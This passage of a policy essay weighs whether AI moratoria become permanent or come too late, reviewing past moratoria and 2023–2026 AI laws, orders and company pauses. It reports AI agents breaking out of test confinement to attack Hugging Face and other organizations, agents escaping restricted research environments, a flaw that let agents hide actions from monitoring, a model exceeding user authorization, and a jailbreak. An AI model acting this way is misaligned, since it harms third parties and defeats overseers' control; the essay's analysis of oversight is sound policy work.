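In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such research can make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. The government promised that the pause would last only until it adopted a new policy, and the NIH lifted it in December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals individually. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. The deadline passed that September without one.

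Both pauses depended on officials finishing a document. The first ended when they did, after three years, so a missed deadline in 2025 doesn't prove that the second will be permanent. But it shows the weakness of making the end of a pause depend on the government's own work. Researchers can't end the pause by making their experiments safer if officials haven't finished the document.

Germany's nuclear moratorium began as a temporary measure and became permanent. Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months while experts reviewed the safety of every plant. In May, the official reactor safety commission reported that German reactors were more robust than Fukushima's in important respects, though not fully protected against an aircraft crash. In June, parliament voted to close all the country's reactors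 by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

But Germany had planned to phase out nuclear power before Merkel's order. An earlier government had passed a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel's own coalition had postponed it only in the autumn of 2010. Fukushima led Germany back to a policy that many voters already supported. By the time the last reactors closed, polls showed that most Germans thought closing them was a mistake. A vote can't easily reverse the closures, because operators have been dismantling the plants.

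The phase-out also shows how hard it is to see the harm a restriction does. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that it cost Germany billions of euros a year. Most of that came from additional deaths caused by pollution from the coal plants that replaced some of the lost electricity, and nobody can identify which deaths those were.

Nuclear power in the United States became expensive without a moratorium. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen described "regulatory ratcheting", in which officials repeatedly tightened safety rules and rarely loosened them. According to Cohen, a large plant cost about $170 million in the early 1970s, and one of the same size finished in 1983 cost about $1.7 billion. Consumer prices rose 2.2-fold between 1973 and 1983, so the real cost grew about 4.5-fold. Cohen blamed new rules for most of this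 increase. Some rules changed during construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

Regulation was only one of the causes. Utilities had started canceling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The engineer Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused most of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Changing rules, poor management and falling productivity all contributed to those indirect costs.

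Politicians have since tried to loosen the rules. In May 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules, and reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. The orders show that accumulated rules need not last forever, but they came about half a century after costs began to climb.

The American restriction on inheritable gene editing expires each year unless Congress renews it, and it has lasted since December 2015. Annual spending laws have prevented the FDA from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an embryo whose edited genes could pass to later generations. A House subcommittee left the restriction out of its spending bill in 2019, but the full committee soon put it back.

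### Replies to the ratchet critique

Barnett chose his examples to illustrate two types of moratorium, so readers cannot use them to estimate how often restrictions last. One of his quickly lifted moratoriums was a 2013 FDA action against genetic screening, which mainly affected a single company. A critic of the ratchet argument could cite other restrictions that ended. The United States repealed Prohibition after 13 years and closed the agency that had controlled airline fares and routes, and most countries lifted their Covid-19 lockdowns. People also notice surviving restrictions more easily than ones that ended without opposition.

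A restriction may also last because people still want it. Few people want nuclear bombs tested in the open air again. The reason for restricting inheritable gene editing also still applies, because a mistake could harm a child and that child's descendants. These bans aren't examples of the ratchet, which requires a restriction to outlast the reason for it. The German phase-out fits the critique better, since it continued after much of the public had changed its mind.

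Competition poses a harder problem for ratchet critics, because it suggests that AI restrictions are more likely to collapse than to last. The moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. Barnett presents the 1963 treaty as turning the moratorium into law, but the two governments signed it only after the moratorium had failed and kept the right to test underground.

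His own essay gives strong reasons to expect something similar with AI. He notes that governments have repeatedly failed to eliminate tax havens because a country that refuses to cooperate gains so much. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more. Computing progress would also make a pause harder to enforce over time. He considers a ban that raises the price of hardware by 1,000 percent and thinks ordinary hardware progress could undo this in a decade. He also cites an estimate that better methods halved the computation needed for computer vision every nine months. If that rate applied to all AI and hardware also kept improving during the ban, the ban's effect on cost would vanish in about two years.

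Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thinks the evidence for that is too weak. One commenter replies that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, Barnett has shown that a permanent pause is unlikely, which should reassure critics who fear a regulatory ratchet.

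It should not reassure them completely, because Barnett's definition requires only a little more than ten years, and competition can take much longer than that to end a restriction. Germany closed its reactors while neighboring France kept most of its own running, and other countries built nuclear plants for decades before the 2025 American reforms. But countries can buy electricity or fuel from their rivals, whereas governments may see falling behind in AI as a military danger. That makes a national AI ban less stable than a national ban on reactors, unless the main rivals have the same ban.

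### What the lifted restrictions had in common

Having an end date does not explain why some restrictions ended and others did not. Germany's moratorium had one and the American rule on gene editing still does, while the 1974 and 2014 pauses ended without one. Expert evidence alone doesn't explain it either, since Germany's reactor review was fairly favorable.

The better explanation for why some restrictions ended and others lasted is who wanted the restricted activity to continue. The scientists who proposed the 1974 moratorium wanted to do the experiments, and the agencies that paused funding in 2014 wanted to support at least some of the research. Both restrictions were narrow, and officials or scientists replaced them with a process for approving the work under conditions. Opponents of nuclear power and inheritable gene editing, by contrast, had objections that no single safety review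 could answer. Many of them saw the trigger as a chance to stop something they already opposed.

Seven cases chosen for their fame can't establish this pattern, but it fits a distinction Bostrom draws about government moratoriums on AI. He thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical, technical reasons than if it grows out of a political movement that treats superintelligence itself as shameful. A rule that delays a model until its developer has installed particular safeguards resembles the precautions agreed at Asilomar. A ban passed after an AI disaster, with the support of voters who already feared for their jobs, would be closer to Germany's phase-out. Many of the ban's supporters would want to keep it even if researchers found a way to make AI safe.

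## What AI rules and pauses have done so far

The record of AI restrictions goes back only to 2023. The table shows what had happened to the main restrictions by early December 2026. A restriction has tightened if it became stricter or broader, held if it stayed the same, loosened if lawmakers weakened or postponed it, and lapsed if it is no longer in force.

| Restriction | What happened next | Result |
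|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Lapsed |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The governor vetoed it | Never took effect |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | The state replaced it with a lighter law in May 2026 | Loosened |
| EU duties for models above 10^25 FLOP, 2024 | They began to apply in August 2025 | Held |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, 2024 | The EU postponed them in July 2026 | Loosened |
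| EU bans on certain uses, 2024 | The same 2026 law added new ones | Tightened |
| US rule extending AI export controls to most of the world, 2025 | The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply | Lapsed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | It has applied since January 2026 | Held |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | The state softened it in March 2026, before it took effect | Loosened |
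| Illinois' SB 315, 2026 | It takes effect in January 2027 | Too early to tell |
| US order against two Anthropic models, 2026 | The government lifted it after 19 days | Lapsed |
| OpenAI's training pauses of August 2026 | Both were over by August 28 | Lapsed |
| Anthropic's halts to tests and training, 2026 | The training halt lasted several weeks | Lapsed, at least in part |
| OpenAI's wider pause of September 2026 | Training resumed after 11 days | Lapsed |
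| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The model missed its planned October release | Held |

### American executive orders

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, their security for model weights and the results of their safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department defined which models were covered, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The department also had to update its definition regularly, so the threshold could change as AI developed.

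Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, before the department had finished the permanent reporting rule it had proposed. A second order, in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order.

The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, which is evidence against a regulatory ratchet. But executive orders are unusually easy to remove, since a new president can cancel one with a signature. Trump revoked this one because he had campaigned on repealing it, not because tests had shown that large models were safe. A deferral critic can fairly complain that the government stopped collecting evidence while the models were still improving.

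Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days to examine certain new models before other trusted partners receive them (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks determine whether the order covers it, so coverage now depends on capability rather than the amount of computation. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline.

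On June 12, ten days after signing that order, the administration used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Because Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

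Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Anthropic did not change the model but added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time in the company's tests. A government testing unit evaluated both the old and the new safeguards. Mythos 5 remained available only to a limited number of vetted American organizations.

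This is the closest thing so far to a real test of a government restriction on a leading AI model, and it should modify both critics' views. Officials who already have emergency powers can act within days of a report, so the two years that some deferral critics assume the state needs applies to new legislation. The officials in this case lifted the restriction within three weeks, so ratchet critics can no longer say that officials never dare to lift one on a powerful model.

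They might still dislike how it happened. The order had no public release condition, and Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic executives negotiated directly with federal agencies. A small company without such access might have waited much longer. Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same software flaws. If so, the order deprived people of a useful product for 19 days without making attacks much harder.

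### Laws in three states, and a repeal in Colorado

California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out large models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but doesn't forbid any release. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

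New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned unreasonably risky releases, as SB 1047 would have, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. She signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, but the state has already opened a registration portal and announced an enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

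Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on July 6. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of advanced AI developers. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed version of the bill from before the signing, the yearly audits start in 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. If the federal government adopts equivalent rules, a developer can comply with those instead.

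A ratchet critic can see the rules tightening across these three laws. California allowed 15 days for incident reports, New York allowed three, and Illinois kept New York's deadline and added audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states share a core template, which fits the critic's claim that extending a rule is easier than creating one. A company that operates in all three states must meet the strictest version of each duty, so its burden grows even if no state tightens its own law.

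The pattern is weaker than it looks. New York's 72-hour deadline was already in the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, before California had enacted anything, so it can't have been an extension of California's rule. Each legislature also had to hold its own vote. States can also loosen their rules. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about jobs or housing, never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court, and on May 14, 2026, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase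 State AI* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American thresholds. The act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk". The model's provider must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

Other parts of the act regulate high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, regardless of the model's size. Most of the duties for these uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The EU then passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027,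 or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026.

The new bans expand the act but don't fit the ratchet critique well, because they deal with a distinct harm and legislators had to agree on them openly. The postponement is better evidence for the deferral critique. The act became law in August 2024, and companies will have had 40 months before the first high-risk duties apply, compared with only 24 months in the earlier example of a slow legislative response.

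### How a fixed threshold covers more models

The American compute threshold shows how quickly a fixed threshold can come to cover more models. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so Biden's threshold of 10^26 was about twice the compute of any training run then known. California, New York and Illinois later adopted the same number. But the compute used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and the threshold now covers quite a few models.

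Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of frontier models. They projected that the total computation available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. They then divided that training computation among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models at least a tenth the size of the largest accounted for 90 percent of training computation. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

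They also tested a relative threshold, which covers any new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Year | All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

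The 90 percent intervals for 2028 run from 103 to 306 models above the European threshold, 45 to 148 above the American one, and 7 to 35 for the relative threshold.

The first two columns are running totals and the last counts one year's releases, so comparing them across a row exaggerates the difference. Comparing only new models is fairer. The medians imply that about seven models crossed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and about 34 will in 2028, while the relative threshold covers roughly 15 in both years. The running totals also include some older models that will be out of use by 2028.

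Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, and the real numbers all fell within its intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but the test was easy to pass because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. They caution that the medians are probably too low because their source lists only notable models, but also that some of the models they count will be outside the laws' reach, for example because a Chinese company releases them only in China.

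Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, cite this growth as an argument against compute thresholds, warning that lawmakers who target the biggest models will end up regulating many more than they intended. The forecast supports their prediction that the number of regulated models will grow, but how much harm this does depends on the duties imposed. A company that already has a safety framework can apply it to a tenth model with much less work than it took for the first. The heaviest duties in the three state laws apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up below that level that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 would have to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but would not need a framework or an audit.

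A dangerous model remains dangerous after larger ones are built. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a system that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the 81st such system can help as much as the first, and the law ought to cover both. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on this question. Growing coverage is a ratchet only if the newly covered models are safe, and a count of FLOP can't show whether they are. A threshold that moves with the largest models would keep the number of covered models steady, but it might end oversight of a dangerous model merely because a rival had trained a bigger one.

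### Company pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In response, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release and resumed after two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold longer, until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

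Anthropic had similar trouble. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had breached real organizations during misconfigured tests, some of which had taken place months earlier. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It is less clear when the evaluations resumed.

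OpenAI's next pause was broader. On September 20 a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and soon extended the pause to other training, testing and internal use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. This time it stated a condition for ending the pause. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that work would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

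OpenAI tested its restricted research environments by having teams of AI agents try to escape from them, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1.

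OpenAI did try to gather evidence before ending the pause, and the pause produced some safety work. But OpenAI chose the test and judged the result itself, and it described the test publicly on October 23, three weeks after training had restarted. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

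The last case is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorized it to do. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described the decision on September 28. OpenAI is not known to have set a new date or a condition for release.

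Most of these pauses followed an accident, not a trigger the company had written down beforehand. The nearest exception came in August, when OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, because the model might have reached the company's "Critical" level. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks without an accident or a preset trigger.

Deferral critics see this as a bad sign. OpenAI had declared a model "High" in cyber capability five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its trigger had worked as designed, but the safeguards that followed did not prevent the attack. Company triggers mostly concern what a model might help a customer do after release, whereas these models did damage during the companies' own tests. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Those organizations could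 repair their systems, but a company can't rely on learning from accidents unless the first serious one is survivable.

Still, the pauses show how quickly a developer can stop when it wants to. OpenAI halted the September run without spending months confirming a test result, because the model had already escaped and nobody had to infer from a test that it could. Clear evidence led to a faster response, as supporters of conditional strategies would expect. They now need to explain how to get equally clear evidence before anyone is harmed.

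The company pauses ended quickly, but that is only weak evidence against a regulatory ratchet. A company loses money every day that it can't train or sell a model, so it has a strong reason to end its own pause, while an official who has restricted someone else's model does not. If anything, the short pauses suggest the opposite risk, that a developer under commercial pressure will decide too early that its safeguards are good enough.

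### How much three years can prove

Six of the 11 government measures in the first table have loosened or lapsed, and only one has tightened. This is weaker evidence against the ratchet critique than it first appears, because most of the loosening happened before the rules applied to anyone. Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, New York softened a law before companies had to obey it, and the EU postponed duties that had not begun.

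Dickinson and Frazier argue that statutes are hard to repeal because companies reorganize around them and the people who run compliance programs gain an interest in keeping them. This ratchet can't operate on a law that never comes into force. Of the statutory duties in the table, only California's and the EU's rules for large models apply, and they have applied for 11 and 16 months respectively. Both have held, but neither has been in force long enough to show whether legislators would repeal it once it was no longer needed.

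The surviving American laws are also mild. In California, a developer can release a model it considers risky as long as it publishes the required information and tells the truth. The free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) even calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Such a law would do little harm even if it were permanent, so K in the earlier worked example is small. But these laws also give deferral critics little of what they want, since none lets a state block a model for being too dangerous.

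The more burdensome restrictions were the export rule, the order against Fable 5 and the company pauses. All but the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra ended quickly, but a powerful company wanted each one to end. Controls on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, have switched between tightening and loosening more than once. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Members of Congress now want a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. The controls have outlasted every other measure here, and ratchet critics can reasonably cite them, although the rivalry that motivated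 them continues.

American politics may also be about to change. For two years the main federal effort was to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trump then tried to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote.

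The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it as a federal minimum, which would override only weaker state laws. States could then raise their requirements at any time, but none could go below the federal level unless Congress lowered it.

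## Design features that answer the deferral critic

The designers of a conditional strategy can choose how much uncertainty sets off the trigger, how early it fires, and who decides that it has fired, although they can't make AI's dangers easy to measure or legislatures quick to act. Six design features based on these choices weaken the premises of the deferral critique.

### Acting when risk cannot be ruled out

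The deferral critic assumes that convincing evidence of a dangerous capability may not exist until a dangerous system does. A developer can avoid this problem by acting whenever it can't rule the danger out. If a model succeeds at the tasks in the easier proxy tests, the developer adds the safeguards at once and removes them only if harder tests show that the model is below the threshold.

This works only if the developer looks for the model's limits. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) explains that evaluators find a limit by setting harder and harder tasks until the model starts to fail. He worries that companies publish exploratory results instead, which describe what a model can do without establishing its limits.

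Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on this basis for biological weapons in 2025. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how much time this approach can save. Twenty-five days before OpenAI declared that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls.

The approach stops working once models pass the tests. METR built AI research tasks that took experts eight hours, and Painter reports that models already did about as well as the experts had done in their first two hours. He expected almost every dangerous capability to become harder to rule out. If AI systems learn to improve themselves, developers may be unable to rule out any. The trigger would then fire for every leading model and no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Painter suggests that developers might have to use other triggers, such as incident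 reports, and argue that their safeguards work rather than that their models are too weak to do harm.

### Thresholds early enough to cover the lead time

The next premise is that safeguards and laws take time, so a trigger that fires at the last moment leaves too little time to respond. A designer can allow for this by estimating how much models could improve during the response and setting the trigger that far below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 40 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. A developer that tests twice a year and keeps its safeguards ready may need 11 months to respond, during which the horizon would grow almost sevenfold, so its trigger should be at about 6 hours. If it tested monthly, it could respond within six months and set the trigger at about 14 hours.

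The tests also have to come early in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. If a developer checks a threshold only before release, even a very low one will not protect anyone from a model still in training or internal use.

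*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes an early trigger of this kind. Its four minimum safeguards would apply once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. For example, developers would need tools to detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power. Anthropic's current threshold requires AI that compresses two years of progress into one. A company where AI leads a quarter of the development work has arguably met the paper's threshold but might be far from meeting Anthropic's.

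Painter, who advises companies on their policies, has seen thresholds lead them to hire security and safety staff they would not otherwise have hired, because managers realize that unfinished security work could delay their next model. This is one adviser's impression, but it suggests that a threshold can be useful before any model reaches it. Anthropic now plans less far ahead. Williams and Freund report that its old policy planned safeguards for two levels beyond its models' current capabilities, whereas version 3.0 plans for only one.

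An early threshold can fail because of poor measurement. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 included both the 6-hour trigger and the 40-hour danger level in the example. The threshold may also be too demanding for small companies. One person told Painter that a startup with 30 employees might have to stop all its research to set up advanced security.

### A date on which action starts anyway

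A company that would bear the cost of acting can always ask for more evidence. A calendar backstop makes that tactic less useful, because action starts on a set date unless someone shows that it is unnecessary. For example, a law might require filters on biology questions from January 2028 unless a laboratory trial showed that AI gave novices no meaningful help. Companies could submit evidence before then, and an agency would decide whether it was good enough. If the results were missing or ambiguous, the filters would become mandatory. A company that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to pay for the trial and finish it quickly.

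American environmental law has used this method. In 1984, Congress set a series of dates on which landfilling various hazardous wastes would become illegal. Each ban would apply unless the Environmental Protection Agency found that it wasn't needed to protect health and the environment, or set treatment standards under which disposal could continue. The agency finished the last main set of standards in May 1990, the month of the final deadline. Companies would have gained from delay under an ordinary deadline, but under this law a delay would have stopped them from putting the wastes in landfills.

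AI companies have so far used fixed dates mainly for reporting. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't have to restrict anything on those dates. The closest thing in AI law to a restriction that takes effect on a fixed date is the EU's set of duties for high-risk systems, whose start date did not depend on any new evidence of danger. The EU postponed that date when the technical standards weren't ready. Legislators can always move a date, and they are more likely to do so if nobody has prepared for it.

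A backstop date also isn't tied to model capabilities, which may improve a great deal before it arrives. It is therefore useful only alongside a trigger that can fire sooner.

### Preparing before the trigger

Governments and companies can shorten the lead time by doing some of the work in advance, instead of moving the trigger earlier. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the most developed case for governments to do this. They argue that it takes years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and design flexible legal powers, so a government that begins only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation while placing very little burden on AI companies.

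Many of Winter and Bullock's proposals would give officials better information. Developers would report test results and security measures to the federal government, publish the less sensitive information, and eventually undergo audits. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Their proposals would also protect employees who report a serious danger, even if no one has broken the law.

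Other proposals would help officials act on what they learn. Congress would give the government's AI testing center a permanent legal basis and more money, and a reserve corps of private experts could help in an emergency. The government would write voluntary standards for protecting model weights, and could require companies to meet them to win federal contracts. An agency, rather than the legislature, would decide which models are advanced enough to regulate. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

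Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market, an immediate ban, and a licensing system that would allow only AI already proven safe. They oppose blocking state AI laws before federal rules exist to replace them. They mention if-then commitments only as one way to make rules more flexible. They deliberately do not propose a large expansion of emergency powers, because governments can abuse such powers. They cite a dispute in which, they say, the Department of War appeared to use them to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

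A deferral critic would find this plan incomplete. It would help officials detect a problem and decide what to do, but none of the listed measures would let them stop a dangerous model. They would still need a new law or an existing emergency power, such as the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Winter and Bullock also want governments to regulate once the need is clear, but even a well-prepared government could wait indefinitely for that clarity.

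The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, leaves the same question open. It asks the US government to back work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. At launch, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026), and about 90 more soon joined them. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, and it sets no date or trigger for using the tools.

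The signers want tools because slowing down alone is risky. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think a company that slowed down alone might lose ground to less cautious rivals. The companies want a neutral system that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

The request was modest enough to attract people who disagree about much else, and one signer, Dean Ball, has warned that early AI rules may lock in mistakes. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Ball as saying that he doesn't know whether a slowdown will be necessary but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent". The signers are still a small minority: about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally Mowshowitz reproduces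 that uses rough staff numbers from LinkedIn.

Nate Soares, who has called for a global ban on advanced AI, thinks the letter understates the danger. He objects to its saying only that society "may need" time, and he doubts that better security and oversight could control machines that improve themselves. Mowshowitz replies that the vague wording was deliberate and helped win signatures. Both may be right, since a letter that named a trigger would have done more to answer the deferral critique, but fewer people would have signed it. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) went further, calling on AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify.

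Companies can also prepare their safeguards early. Painter thinks much of the pressure to use escape clauses comes from companies that expect to reach a threshold before their safeguards are ready. A company with tested safeguards gives up much less by keeping its promise.

### Judgment by someone who does not bear the cost

Companies produce much of the evidence about their own models and can keep finding it inconclusive. An outside evaluator can make this harder by examining the evidence inside the company and publishing conclusions. Letting the evaluator decide whether the trigger has been reached would be a stronger safeguard, but the leading companies have so far agreed only to the examination and publication.

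In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

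Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on November 16 with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | A main limit |
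|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Model capabilities and behavior | Paid by Anthropic and also its business partner |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control | Four months, with preapproved staff contacts |
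| OpenAI | METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR may publicly question any redaction the company requires. Accenture's independence is weaker. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the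 companies they assess.

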